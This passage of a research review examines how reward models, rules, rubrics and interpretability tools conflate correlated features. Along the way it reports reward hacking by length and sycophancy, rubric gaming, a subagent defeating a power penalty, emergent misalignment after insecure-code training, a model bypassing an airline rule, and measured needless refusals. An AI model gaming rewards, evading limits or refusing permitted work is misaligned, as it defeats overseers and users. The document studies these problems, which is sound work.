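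Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and answer order low-complexity biases, because removing a few directions from the reward model's activations can largely or partly correct them. They call sycophancy and sensitivity to style high-complexity biases. To check this division, they trained a linear classifier to detect each feature from the activations, removed the direction it used, and trained another. For length, the first classifier's AUROC was between 0.84 and 1.00 (0.5 is chance) and the second's was between 0.51 and 0.77, so one direction had carried most of the information about length.

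The evidence for classing style as not correctable is weaker. Removing one direction lowered the AUROC for style from between 0.66 and 0.85 to between 0.53 and 0.62. These results are fairly similar to those for answer order, which the paper counts as correctable.

### Why agreement with the user is harder to remove

Rewarding agreement with the user can help, because the user is sometimes right when the reward model is wrong. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for agreeing with the user and 1 point for the answer it would otherwise choose. When the two answers differ, the user's wins by 2 points to 1, whether or not it is correct. Removing the 2 points would prevent errors when the user is wrong and the model is right, but cause them when the user is right and the model is wrong.

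The AllenAI model shows this trade-off most clearly. In the table, harmful agreement means siding with a wrong user on questions the model could answer, and helpful agreement means siding with a correct user on questions it could not.

| Test | Harmful agreement, before → after | Helpful agreement, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-MC (mathematics) | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
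| PlausibleQA (factual questions) | 26.5% → 23.2% | 70.1% → 27.5% |
| BigBench (mixed tasks) | 55.4% → 52.4% | 78.0% → 19.6% |

Harmful agreement fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of five models and four tests, and helpful agreement fell in 18. A better direction would separate the two kinds of agreement, but linear classifiers trained to do so had AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.77. This test is harder than the one for length because it requires distinguishing good agreement from bad, not just detecting agreement. To tell them apart, a reward model needs information about whether the user is right, and if it lacks that information, adjusting its activations can't supply it.

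### Do length and agreement share a representation?

If a reward model represents two biases in similar ways, a policy that learns to exploit one may also learn to exploit the other. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared three exploits: agreeing with users, writing at length, and gaming the tests that check code. In a plot of the reward model's activations, answers that exploited agreement and length occupied nearly the same region, while those that gamed code tests formed a separate cluster nearby.

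The plot alone is weak evidence because it uses t-SNE, which flattens many dimensions into two and can distort distances. The overlap might also reflect the type of text, since agreement and length exploits occur in ordinary prose and code exploits in programs. But detectors trained on the activations gave similar results. A detector trained on agreement exploits had an AUROC of 0.82 for agreement, 0.77 for length and 0.58 for code. One trained on length exploits scored 0.79 for length, 0.75 for agreement and 0.55 for code.

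The policies' behaviour fits this account less well. Beigi and colleagues trained a policy to exploit one weakness, then measured how often it exploited all three.

| Exploit in training | Agreement | Length | Code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 8.1% | 4.2% |
| Agreement | 72.4% | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| Length | 41.8% | 52.3% | 22.6% |
| Code tests | 58.7% | 31.4% | 61.3% |

Training on agreement greatly increased exploitation of length, but training on length raised agreement by only 5.6 points. Training on code tests raised agreement by 22.5 points, although the reward model represented those two exploits less similarly than agreement and length. Similarity in the reward model's activations therefore can't be the main reason exploits spread from one to another. The policies may instead have learned something more general about pursuing high scores.

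Length and agreement don't always increase together. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly. Other users had judged the writer at fault in every post. Answers that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. A policy under pressure to write less might therefore do so by agreeing more. Whether corrections to a reward model have this effect is a separate question.

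### What optimisation adds

Yudkowsky's point about the smile recogniser also applies to reward models. A reward model's slight preference for length rarely matters when it compares two ordinary answers, but a policy trained on its scores learns to produce whatever scores highest. Reward hacking means getting high scores without doing the task well, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from April 2026, describes amplifying superficial traits such as length as its most common form.

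RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Let β be the weight of this penalty and π₀(*y* | *x*) the starting model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x*. The policy that best satisfies the training objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(*y* | *x*) e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β).

If one answer scores higher than another by *d*, training multiplies the odds in its favour by e^(*d*/β). Suppose two answers have the same content and the starting model is equally likely to give either, but the longer one scores 0.3 points more. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that lead corresponds to only a 57% chance that the longer answer is preferred. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by 20, so the policy gives the longer answer 95% of the time. With β = 0.05, the same lead multiplies the odds by about 400.

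In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, ordinary RLHF lengthened the average answer from 148 to 347 tokens (words or pieces of words), while a measure of overlap with reference answers rose only from 21.4 to 23.1. The overlap measure improved along with the reward for about the first 3,500 steps, then declined as the reward kept rising. Longer answers were probably better at first, until the policy began to add words without adding substance.

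How much longer answers get depends on the reward model and the training set-up. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and no length penalty, answers grew only from 192 to 204 tokens. Skywork-Llama-8B gives padded answers lower scores, at least on mathematics. The training run was also short and capped answers at 256 tokens, which left little room for growth.

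### How much of the preference for length is legitimate?

Some researchers object to treating every link between length and reward as a bias. An answer that explains a step or covers an important exception has to be longer than one that leaves it out. Lamparth and colleagues, who study length as a source of reward hacking, cite several findings that support this objection. Hu and colleagues found that reward scores rise with length when the extra words carry information. Zhao and colleagues found that the rise flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens, which would fit if further words add less and less.

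Bu and colleagues examined two methods for reducing the effect of length on a reward model's scores. One balances the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data, and the other scores length separately from quality. Both reduced the effect, but they also made the model worse at predicting human preferences. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

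A reward model that accurately predicts annotators' choices can still misjudge quality, because annotators can also mistake length for thoroughness. Mahmoud and colleagues had AI judges compare a policy's answers before and after training on scores from a written rubric. The trained policy did better on completeness, by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but worse on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. This was a single training run, but it suggests that a policy can add real information and still produce worse answers.

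Much of the dispute about length comes from using one word for two different measurements of its effect. Comparing ordinary answers of different lengths mixes the effect of length with the effect of the content that made them longer. Padding an answer without adding content isolates the effect of length. A reward model that can judge content directly should lose little accuracy if it ignores length, but one that judges content poorly will lose a cue that often pointed to the better answer.

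The newer models in Fein and colleagues' tests penalised padding in mathematics, yet their scores on the varied answers in RewardBench2 correlated positively with length (0.27 to 0.47). For the AllenAI model, the correction that made padded correct answers win more often also raised that correlation from 0.37 to 0.44, so a developer aiming for zero correlation would have rejected the correction.

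## How do written specifications group features?

Reward models learn their groupings from examples, but people also write groupings down in specifications, such as laws, formulas and grading rubrics. A specification states what a system should do or what a category covers. Its author usually cares about something that is hard to check, so they name an easier-to-check condition that usually accompanies it. Legal philosophers were arguing about how to handle cases where one is present without the other long before AI researchers encountered the problem.

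### Vehicles in the park

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a legal rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the core depends on purpose. People see at once that the rule excludes a noisy car because they know that such a rule must aim at quiet or the safety of pedestrians. As a harder case, Fuller imagined local patriots who want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial.

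Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, argues that this example undermines Fuller's view of language. The truck is puzzling only because it is a vehicle in the ordinary sense. Nobody would wonder whether the rule forbids a memorial bed of poppies. The rule's words therefore have a meaning apart from its purpose, which is why the two can conflict.

An earlier paper, Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), describes such conflicts in general. A rule is over-inclusive if it covers cases that its purpose does not, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that its purpose does cover. A minimum driving age of 16 does both, since it excludes some responsible 15-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. "No dogs allowed" keeps a well-behaved guide dog out of a restaurant but doesn't mention bears. In the park, the text and the purposes that Fuller suggested give these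 results:

| Case | Text of the rule | Purposes (quiet and safety) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | Forbidden | Both count against it |
| Ambulance on a call | Forbidden | Both count against it |
| Truck on a pedestal | Forbidden, if it is still a vehicle | Neither counts against it |
| Silent drone | Unclear | Only safety counts against it |

The rule is over-inclusive for the truck. The ambulance is a less simple exception because it is as loud and fast as any car, so the rule's purposes give no reason to admit it unless "safety" includes the patient's safety. Most people would let it in because they also care about saving lives. Schauer therefore distinguishes between consulting the purpose behind one rule and consulting every reason that bears on a case.

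If "vehicle" does not cover drones, the rule is under-inclusive for safety, because a drone can fall on someone. Banning cars serves both of the rule's purposes, quiet and safety, because cars are loud and dangerous, but banning drones may serve only safety. Anyone applying the purpose instead of the text must therefore first decide which purpose matters more.

In Schauer's account, a real rule is "entrenched", meaning that it gives people a reason to follow its wording even when doing so doesn't serve the rule's purpose. People can set aside a rule of thumb in such cases. An officer told to ticket everyone driving above 55 miles per hour has less to decide than one told to "ensure safe driving", and a legislature may want to limit the officer's discretion in this way. In a review of Schauer's book on the subject, DeCew reports Schauer's view that over- and under-inclusive rules are not defective.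 A rule differs from a learned shortcut in that its author may know it will give the wrong result in some cases and accept this.

Schauer also describes a position in between, in which people decide each case on its merits but count the value of having a rule as one of those merits.

### A formula for power

A mathematical definition can look immune to these problems, because nobody has to interpret its words. It can still pick out the wrong thing. One proposal for keeping an AI agent from gaining too much power, called attainable utility preservation, subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward:

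penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |Q_*R*′(*s*, *a*) − Q_*R*′(*s*, ∅)|.

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is an action and ∅ means doing nothing. The sum is over a list of goals *R*′ that the agent doesn't have, and Q is how well the agent could achieve each one from then on if it tried. An action therefore gets a large penalty if it greatly changes what the agent could achieve.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can take over a factory today and won't get another chance. If it does nothing, it could achieve 5, 4 and 6 on three other goals. With the factory, it could achieve 9, 8 and 10, so the penalty for taking over is 12. But the agent could build a second agent that takes over the factory, runs it for the first agent's real goal and obeys no further orders. The first agent could then still achieve only 5, 4 and 6 on the other goals, so the penalty would be 0.

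With some difficulty, Stuart Armstrong constructed a failure of this type, in which a subagent defeats the formula. The formula measures what the agent itself could do, which in ordinary situations is a good guide to how much power serves its goal. Armstrong considers this a case of model splintering and concludes that an AI needs to extend the concept of power to new situations instead of relying on the formula. Adding a term for subagents might help, but it would require a definition of "subagent", which could fail in the same way.

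### A threshold for computing power

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses training computation as a sign of capability. It places extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

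Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, but developers can also improve a model with better methods or data. If reaching some level of capability took 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 and the amount needed halved every year, it would take 7.5 × 10²⁴ by 2026, which is below the threshold. A finished model can also do better if it computes for longer on each question, which is not part of training. A developer could also use 10²⁵ operations to train on poor data and get a mediocre model.

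The Act has remedies for both over-inclusion and under-inclusion. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that this model, exceptionally, doesn't pose the risks in question. The Commission can add a model below the threshold to the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation. Under-inclusion is probably harder to correct, because a provider can count operations during training, but someone has to test a smaller model to find out what it can do. As adopted, the Act applied the duties for these models from August 2025 and gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

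### Alarming words and harmful intent

Developers want chat models to refuse to help with serious harm. Few would write a rule against the word "kill", but requests for help with killing tend to contain such words, so examples of refusal can teach a model to treat the word as a sign of the intent. A common test question, "How can I kill a Python process?", asks how to stop a running program. It comes from XSTest, a benchmark with safe requests that look unsafe. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), a model tested before post-training never refused this question in eight attempts, so if a chat model does refuse it, later training is the more likely cause.

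The form of the refusals in the examples may matter too. According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models refused harmless questions when the example answers contained a statement of refusal, but not when the examples gave only the reasons for refusing. With the reasons-only examples, the model answered a question about how to stop a Python process.

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured how single words affect refusals in eight open models. They took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one influential word with a harmless synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing a neutral word changed them by at most 2 points. They also added highly alarming words, such as slurs and terms for violent crimes, to harmless prompts that one of the models almost always answered. Refusals rose by 37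 points compared with adding neutral words. But in nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have misread the question rather than reacted to the word alone.

Current models refuse needlessly far more often on some tests than on others. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models in August 2026 on several collections of prompts that others had labelled harmless. It counted a reply as a refusal only if two AI judges agreed.

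| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

The models now rarely fail on XSTest. Its questions have been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on these or similar questions. The other two collections are newer and deliberately harder, and some of their prompts may be borderline rather than clearly harmless.

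The table also leaves out requests that a separate classifier stopped before the model finished answering. For Opus 5, the classifier blocked a further 17.4% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, bringing the total to 23.6%, the third highest of the six. In July 2026, Anthropic described Opus 5's rate of needless refusal as among the lowest of any recent model. This agrees with Jordan's count of the refusals that the model wrote itself, but a user whose harmless request fails probably doesn't care which component stopped it. In September, Anthropic wrote that the classifiers for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, would continue to block some harmless uses out of caution, which is deliberate over-inclusion, as with Schauer's entrenched rules.

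In a related grouping, rule-breaking counts as harmful in itself. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Models gave usable help in 24.6% of 19,430 such cases and 4.2% of control cases, so whether a rule deserved obedience made some difference. But even when helping someone get around an unjust, absurd or illegitimate rule didn't call for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, the models refused 59.6% of the time.

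### Rubrics and the quality they stand for

A grading rubric splits the quality of an answer into a list of criteria. Developers use rubrics to train language models on open-ended tasks, where no simple test can show whether an answer is right. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a common formula for the reward. If criterion *k* has weight *w*ₖ, and *s*ₖ is 1 when an AI judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise, then

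*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ.

Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 3 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for saying when to see a doctor, 2 for listing side effects and 2 for mentioning other treatments. A short, correct answer that names the cause and says when to see a doctor scores 6 out of 10. A rambling answer that covers all four items scores 10 out of 10, even if it contains several false statements, because no criterion penalises them.

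The rubric-trained policy in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud et al., 2026) shows the same pattern. Its answers became more complete but less correct and less concise. The paper separates two causes: the judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters. A stronger judge reduces the first problem but can't fully solve the second. Strong AI judges preferred the trained policy when they applied the rubric, but judges of the same class rated it worse overall without one. Because these judges may be biased, the reversal shows that rubric scores and overall quality diverged, but only roughly by how much.

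*Rubric Dropout* proposes a way to watch for the problem during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the same answers. The researchers track how far the training judge overrates the policy, and what fraction of the criteria it marks as met when the stronger judge disagrees. This should reveal a lenient judge but not a missing criterion, because both judges use the same list.

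In that set-up, the judge assesses all the criteria at once, which may itself make it more lenient. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that AI judges were generally less likely to find a rule violated when they saw the full set of 57 rules than when they saw only that rule. If the same is true of grading criteria, adding items to close gaps in a rubric could make the judge less strict about each one.

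Some researchers change the rubric itself. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random subset of its criteria at each training step, so that the policy has no fixed list to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. Revision can add a criterion that nobody wrote if the fault-finding process detects that it is missing, but dropout cannot.

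A rubric can also reject a good answer that its author didn't foresee. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described a test in which the model worked for an airline that did not allow changes to basic economy bookings. *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025) reports that the benchmark's correct response was to refuse a customer's request for a change. The model upgraded the customer's cabin first and then changed the flights. The benchmark counted this as a failure, but Anthropic called the solution insightful and legitimate.

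### Rules and reasons in behaviour documents

Developers also publish long documents about how their models should behave in general. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes the structure of one of these, OpenAI's Model Spec. Each section has one of five levels of authority, from "root" down to "guideline", and when principles conflict, the one from the higher level takes precedence. Some principles set hard limits, others set defaults for when nobody has stated a preference, and others help the model decide grey areas. The document also contains worked examples, and the model is meant to follow the spirit of instructions as well as their letter.

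The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies more on judgement. It contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make biological weapons, but mostly explains what Anthropic wants and why. Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to argue away. It objects that, as in the park example, nobody can foresee every case and a rule followed rigidly can defeat its own purpose. Both companies set a few fixed rules where exceptions would be rare and mistakes very harmful, so the documents differ mainly in their proportion of rules to reasons.

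Anthropic also argues that training a model on a narrow rule can change its behavior more broadly. Suppose a company trains a model always to recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional subject, even when this doesn't serve the user. The model might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user, and act that way in other situations. Training would then have grouped one cautious habit with a general lack of care.

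The best evidence that the effects of narrow training can spread in this way comes from studies of bad behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model then gave hostile or harmful answers to some unrelated questions. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was the same, so the apparent reason for writing it affected what the model learned. Later that year, Anthropic's researchers similarly reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved elsewhere, but much less so if its instructions during training had said that cheating was acceptable.

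Both experiments support the idea that a model can generalise from the meaning of an act. But they used conduct that is normally wrong, and a well-meant rule about professional help may not have the same effect. *Blind Refusal* could describe a milder example, since models that learned to refuse harmful requests also refuse to help with harmless rule-breaking, though the models' developers may have wanted that.

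Zhang and colleagues found that replacing one word with a synonym lowered the refusal rate by up to 28 points. This suggests that needless refusals don't come mainly from a cautious self-image, though a model could have such a self-image and also react to particular words. None of these studies tested Anthropic's argument directly by training one model on the bare rule and another on the same rule with its reason, then comparing them in unrelated conversations.

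General principles may not be able to replace detailed ones. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with feedback based on a single principle, roughly "do what is best for humanity". The training discouraged several unwanted traits that the principle did not name, but longer lists of principles gave finer control over particular harms.

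### Cases where principles conflict

A document with many principles can contain conflicts that its writers never noticed, because the principles agree in familiar cases. Honesty and kindness, for instance, usually lead to the same answer, but they conflict when a proud beginner asks for an opinion on a bad poem. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) searched for such conflicts by giving twelve leading models more than 300,000 scenarios in which they had to put one value ahead of another. The models violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often in the scenarios where they disagreed most.

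The researchers traced the problems to contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and guidance too coarse to distinguish a better response from a worse one. They suggest that developers use disagreement between models to find the passages that need work. This takes little effort, but it will miss any passage that all the models misread in the same way. Disagreement between companies' models can also come from differences in training unrelated to the text. Disagreement is more informative when the models share a specification. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that such models also showed ambiguous readings and needless refusals.

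The Model Spec's levels of authority settle conflicts between a root principle and a guideline, but not between two guidelines. *Mind the Gap* points out that when principles conflict or leave a case open, the training algorithm and the people who label examples determine the outcome. The model then learns these outcomes, although nobody wrote them into the specification.

### Amending the text and relying on a reader

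Anyone can read a written grouping and think of cases where it will fail. A park authority can add an exception for ambulances before anyone needs one. An image classifier that relies on backgrounds can't be corrected this way, because its weights contain no written rule to edit. The airline example shows how quickly a specification can be amended. According to Anthropic's report, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, the model stopped using the workaround when the airline's rules included a statement that they were meant to prevent changes by any route. Whether this was an improvement depends on what the airline wanted. If it sells flexibility as part of a more expensive ticket, a customer who upgrades has paid for the change.

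That amendment worked because the model read the stated purpose as its author meant it. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) tested language models on cases where a rule's text and purpose diverge, such as wearing brand-new shoes where shoes are banned to keep the floor clean. People weigh both in such cases, and the study found evidence that models do too. But a model's answers varied less than those of a group of people. When many officials apply a rule, their different misreadings may partly cancel out, but a single model that handles every case could repeat the same misreading each time. *Speaking of Language* (2026), which discusses whether "vehicle" covers wheelchairs and skateboards, reports that even leading models still sometimes give implausible answers to yes-or-no questions about what a legal term covers.

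An amendment also takes effect more slowly if developers have trained the model on the document instead of including it in the model's instructions. What the model learned from the old text stays in its weights until they train it again. The model may also have learned groupings that were never in the text. For example, a model trained on a refusal policy that covers only harmful intent can still react to the word "kill", and checking the policy line by line would not reveal the error.

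## Do interpretability tools keep correlated features apart?

Researchers look in a model's activations for groupings learned in its weights, because these groupings have no wording to check. We can picture the activations of one layer as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Many properties of an input seem to correspond to directions in this space. We can call each of these directions an internal feature.

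Researchers look for these directions with probes, concept vectors and sparse autoencoders. Each tool fits its directions to data, so it can merge two features that co-occur in that data, as a classifier can.

### How a correlation gets into a probe

A linear probe computes the score *v* · *z* + *b* from the activations *z*, and a positive score indicates that the feature is present. Training fits the direction *v* and the number *b* to labelled examples. A concept vector is a direction like *v* that researchers use to interpret a network or change its activations. They can also compute one without a classifier by subtracting the average activations without the feature from the average with it, as Fein and colleagues did for length.

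Suppose a network represents cows with a direction *u*₁ and grass with a direction *u*₂, both of length 1 and at right angles. In the invented set of 100 photographs, grass appears in 95% of the cow pictures and 5% of the camel pictures. Subtracting the average activation for camel pictures from the average for cow pictures gives *u*₁ + 0.9*u*₂ as the concept vector for "cow". The same method, applied to pictures with and without grass, gives 0.89*u*₁ + *u*₂ for "grass". The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For these two concept vectors it is 0.99, so they point in almost the same direction, even though the network's own directions for cows and grass are at right angles.

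A probe trained as a classifier can avoid this if its data include the five conflict cases. The direction that separates cows from camels by the widest margin is then *u*₁ alone. Without those cases, it is *u*₁ + *u*₂, an equal mixture. Real activations are noisy and probes often have few training examples, so most real probes probably learn a direction between these two.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a probe can detect an object from correlated features alone. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings, they trained an ordinary probe on the image network ResNet-50, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then collected pictures that this probe had wrongly classified as showing the object, and trained a second probe to tell them from other pictures without it. The second probe for horses was therefore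 trained without any pictures of horses. On new pictures, half of which showed the object, the second probes were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones.

The two probes for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary probes for sinks and toilets. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. But some of the similarity was inevitable, because the second probe learned from pictures that had scored high on the first. A picture of a cow, for example, may be mistaken for one of a horse because the two animals look somewhat alike. The experiment is more convincing as a warning about accuracy, since a probe trained without any examples of a concept can apparently score only seven points lower. The paper also reports that probes matched their concepts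 better if they took account of where an object was in the picture and tolerated changes in its position.

### What a successful probe shows

A probe can find a feature that the model doesn't use, like the second digit in Kirichenko and colleagues' images. A probe's success also doesn't show which of several correlated features it has detected, and may come partly from the probe's own training. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites Hewitt and Liang's finding that probes can reach high accuracy on control tasks with random labels.

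Researchers sometimes add an L1 penalty so that a probe relies on only a few units, which they then describe as the units responsible for a behaviour. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* points out that when inputs are correlated, this penalty makes the selection among them arbitrary. Another probe could use different units and be just as accurate.

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers change its activations along the feature's direction and see whether the output changes. This is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy, but it can mislead if the direction is a mixture of features. Suppose a classifier answers "cow" only because of grass. Pushing its activations along *u*₁ + 0.9*u*₂, which combines the animal and grass directions, will make it answer "cow" more often, and a researcher who thinks this vector stands for the animal alone will wrongly conclude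 that the classifier recognises cows.

Probes for different concepts can also depend on the same internal feature. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) examined which internal features contribute to probes in Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. Two features lowered the score for "toxic" and raised the score for "truthful". The paper suggests that they respond to neutral, factual wording, which is common in text that is both truthful and non-toxic. If so, a falsehood in neutral, factual wording would score somewhat higher for truthfulness than it should.

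### Pulling concept vectors apart

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) found that concept vectors for the 40 labelled attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, reflected how often the attributes occur together. Attributes that often co-occur, such as a beard and a moustache, had vectors pointing in similar directions, while those that rarely do, such as a moustache and make-up, had vectors pointing in roughly opposite directions.

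Their correction fits all the vectors together and penalises any pair that is not at right angles. It minimises

L_fit + α‖*CC*ᵀ − *I*‖².

L_fit measures how badly the vectors fit their own labels. The rows of *C* are the concept vectors, scaled to length 1, so *CC*ᵀ is a table of their cosine similarities. *CC*ᵀ would equal *I* if all the vectors were at right angles to each other. For the two nearly identical vectors in the cow example, the second term would be α × 2 × 0.99², or about 1.96α.

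The weight α determines how much separation counts compared with fit. In one image network, values between 0.0001 and 1 made the vectors perpendicular without lowering their average AUROC, and small values raised it slightly. Much larger values made the vectors perpendicular but poor at detecting their attributes. In a separate run, the effects varied between attributes. "Pale skin" became easier to detect, and "young" became harder.

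The researchers then used the vectors to edit portraits with an image generator. Adding the original "necktie" vector also gave people moustaches and glasses, while the corrected vector mostly added only the tie. In another test, they put a timestamp on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a network would use it as a shortcut. They also added a white box to half of the stamped pictures and a tenth of the rest. Subtracting the original timestamp vector from the activations reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures because it also suppressed other features. With the corrected vector, the network did well on both ordinary and stamped pictures.

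In the cow example, rotating the two vectors apart by equal amounts until they are perpendicular recovers *u*₁ and *u*₂ almost exactly, because the network's own directions are perpendicular. A real network might represent beards and moustaches with overlapping directions because they look alike, and making their vectors perpendicular would then make both less accurate. Perpendicular vectors can also still mix features. For example, *u*₁ + *u*₂ and *u*₁ − *u*₂ are perpendicular, but each mixes both features equally. The correction also needs labels for both features, so it can't separate the cow vector from grass if nobody has labelled the grass.

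### How a sparse autoencoder works

Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have units by using directions that overlap slightly, which makes single units hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that is trained to approximate each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, whose entries are called latents. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. Because an SAE needs no labels, it might find features that nobody thought of.

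For activations *a*, the SAE first computes how active each latent is:

*f* = ReLU(*W*_enc(*a* − *b*_dec) + *b*_enc).

Each row of the encoder *W*_enc is the direction that one latent reads. The ReLU allows most latents to be inactive. The SAE then rebuilds the activations:

*â* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec.

Each active latent adds its own direction, a column of the decoder *W*_dec, in proportion to its activity. The bias *b*_dec is a fixed vector that the SAE adds every time. Training minimises

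‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, which reduces the number of latents active at once. Some designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the most active latents.

This loss does not reward a latent for having one meaning, so training will mix two features in one latent if that lowers the loss. Researchers interpret the latents afterwards, usually by reading the text on which each is most active.

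### Feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that reconstruction error can cause an SAE with too few latents to mix correlated features. To see why, suppose there are two perpendicular internal features of length 1. Feature 1 appears alone with probability 0.3 and together with feature 2 with probability 0.1. Otherwise, neither appears. The SAE has one latent, which reads and writes the same direction *l* of length 1, with no bias and no sparsity penalty.

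The SAE rebuilds *a* as (*l* · *a*)*l*, so its error is ‖*a*‖² − (*l* · *a*)². The first part doesn't depend on *l*. Minimising the average error therefore means maximising the average of (*l* · *a*)², which equals *l*ᵀ*Ml* with

*M* = [[0.4, 0.1], [0.1, 0.1]].

Each diagonal entry of *M* is the probability of one feature, and the other two entries are the probability that both occur together. The best direction is the eigenvector of *M* with the largest eigenvalue, about 0.430. It points along feature 1 plus 0.30 times feature 2.

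| Input | Probability | Error if the latent is feature 1 | Error if the latent is the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone | 0.3 | 0 | 0.084 |
| Both features | 0.1 | 1 | 0.445 |
| Neither | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.100 | 0.070 |

The mixture is slightly wrong whenever feature 1 appears alone, but it more than halves the large error when both features appear and reduces the overall error by 30%. If we swap the probabilities, so that feature 1 appears alone with probability 0.1 and with feature 2 with probability 0.3, the best direction contains 0.85 of feature 2. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for both sets of probabilities and found that it was lowest at a mixture, with or without a sparsity penalty.

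Leaving out the bias makes the calculation simple but exaggerates the problem, because even independent features would mix a little when they happened to appear together. The researchers also trained single-latent SAEs with a bias, using several relationships between the features:

| When feature 2 appears | What the latent learned | Effect of a stronger sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of feature 1 | Feature 1 only | None needed |
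| Only with feature 1 | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 | Didn't help |
| More often with feature 1 than without | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 | Removed the mixing |
| Less often with feature 1 than without | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 | Didn't help |

In the independent case, the bias took on the direction of feature 2 instead. The penalty helps in the third case because a mixed latent is also active when feature 2 appears alone, which increases the penalty. If feature 2 never appears alone, mixing it in doesn't increase the penalty. With a second latent, the SAE recovered both features in the two correlated cases tested, one with positive correlation and one with negative.

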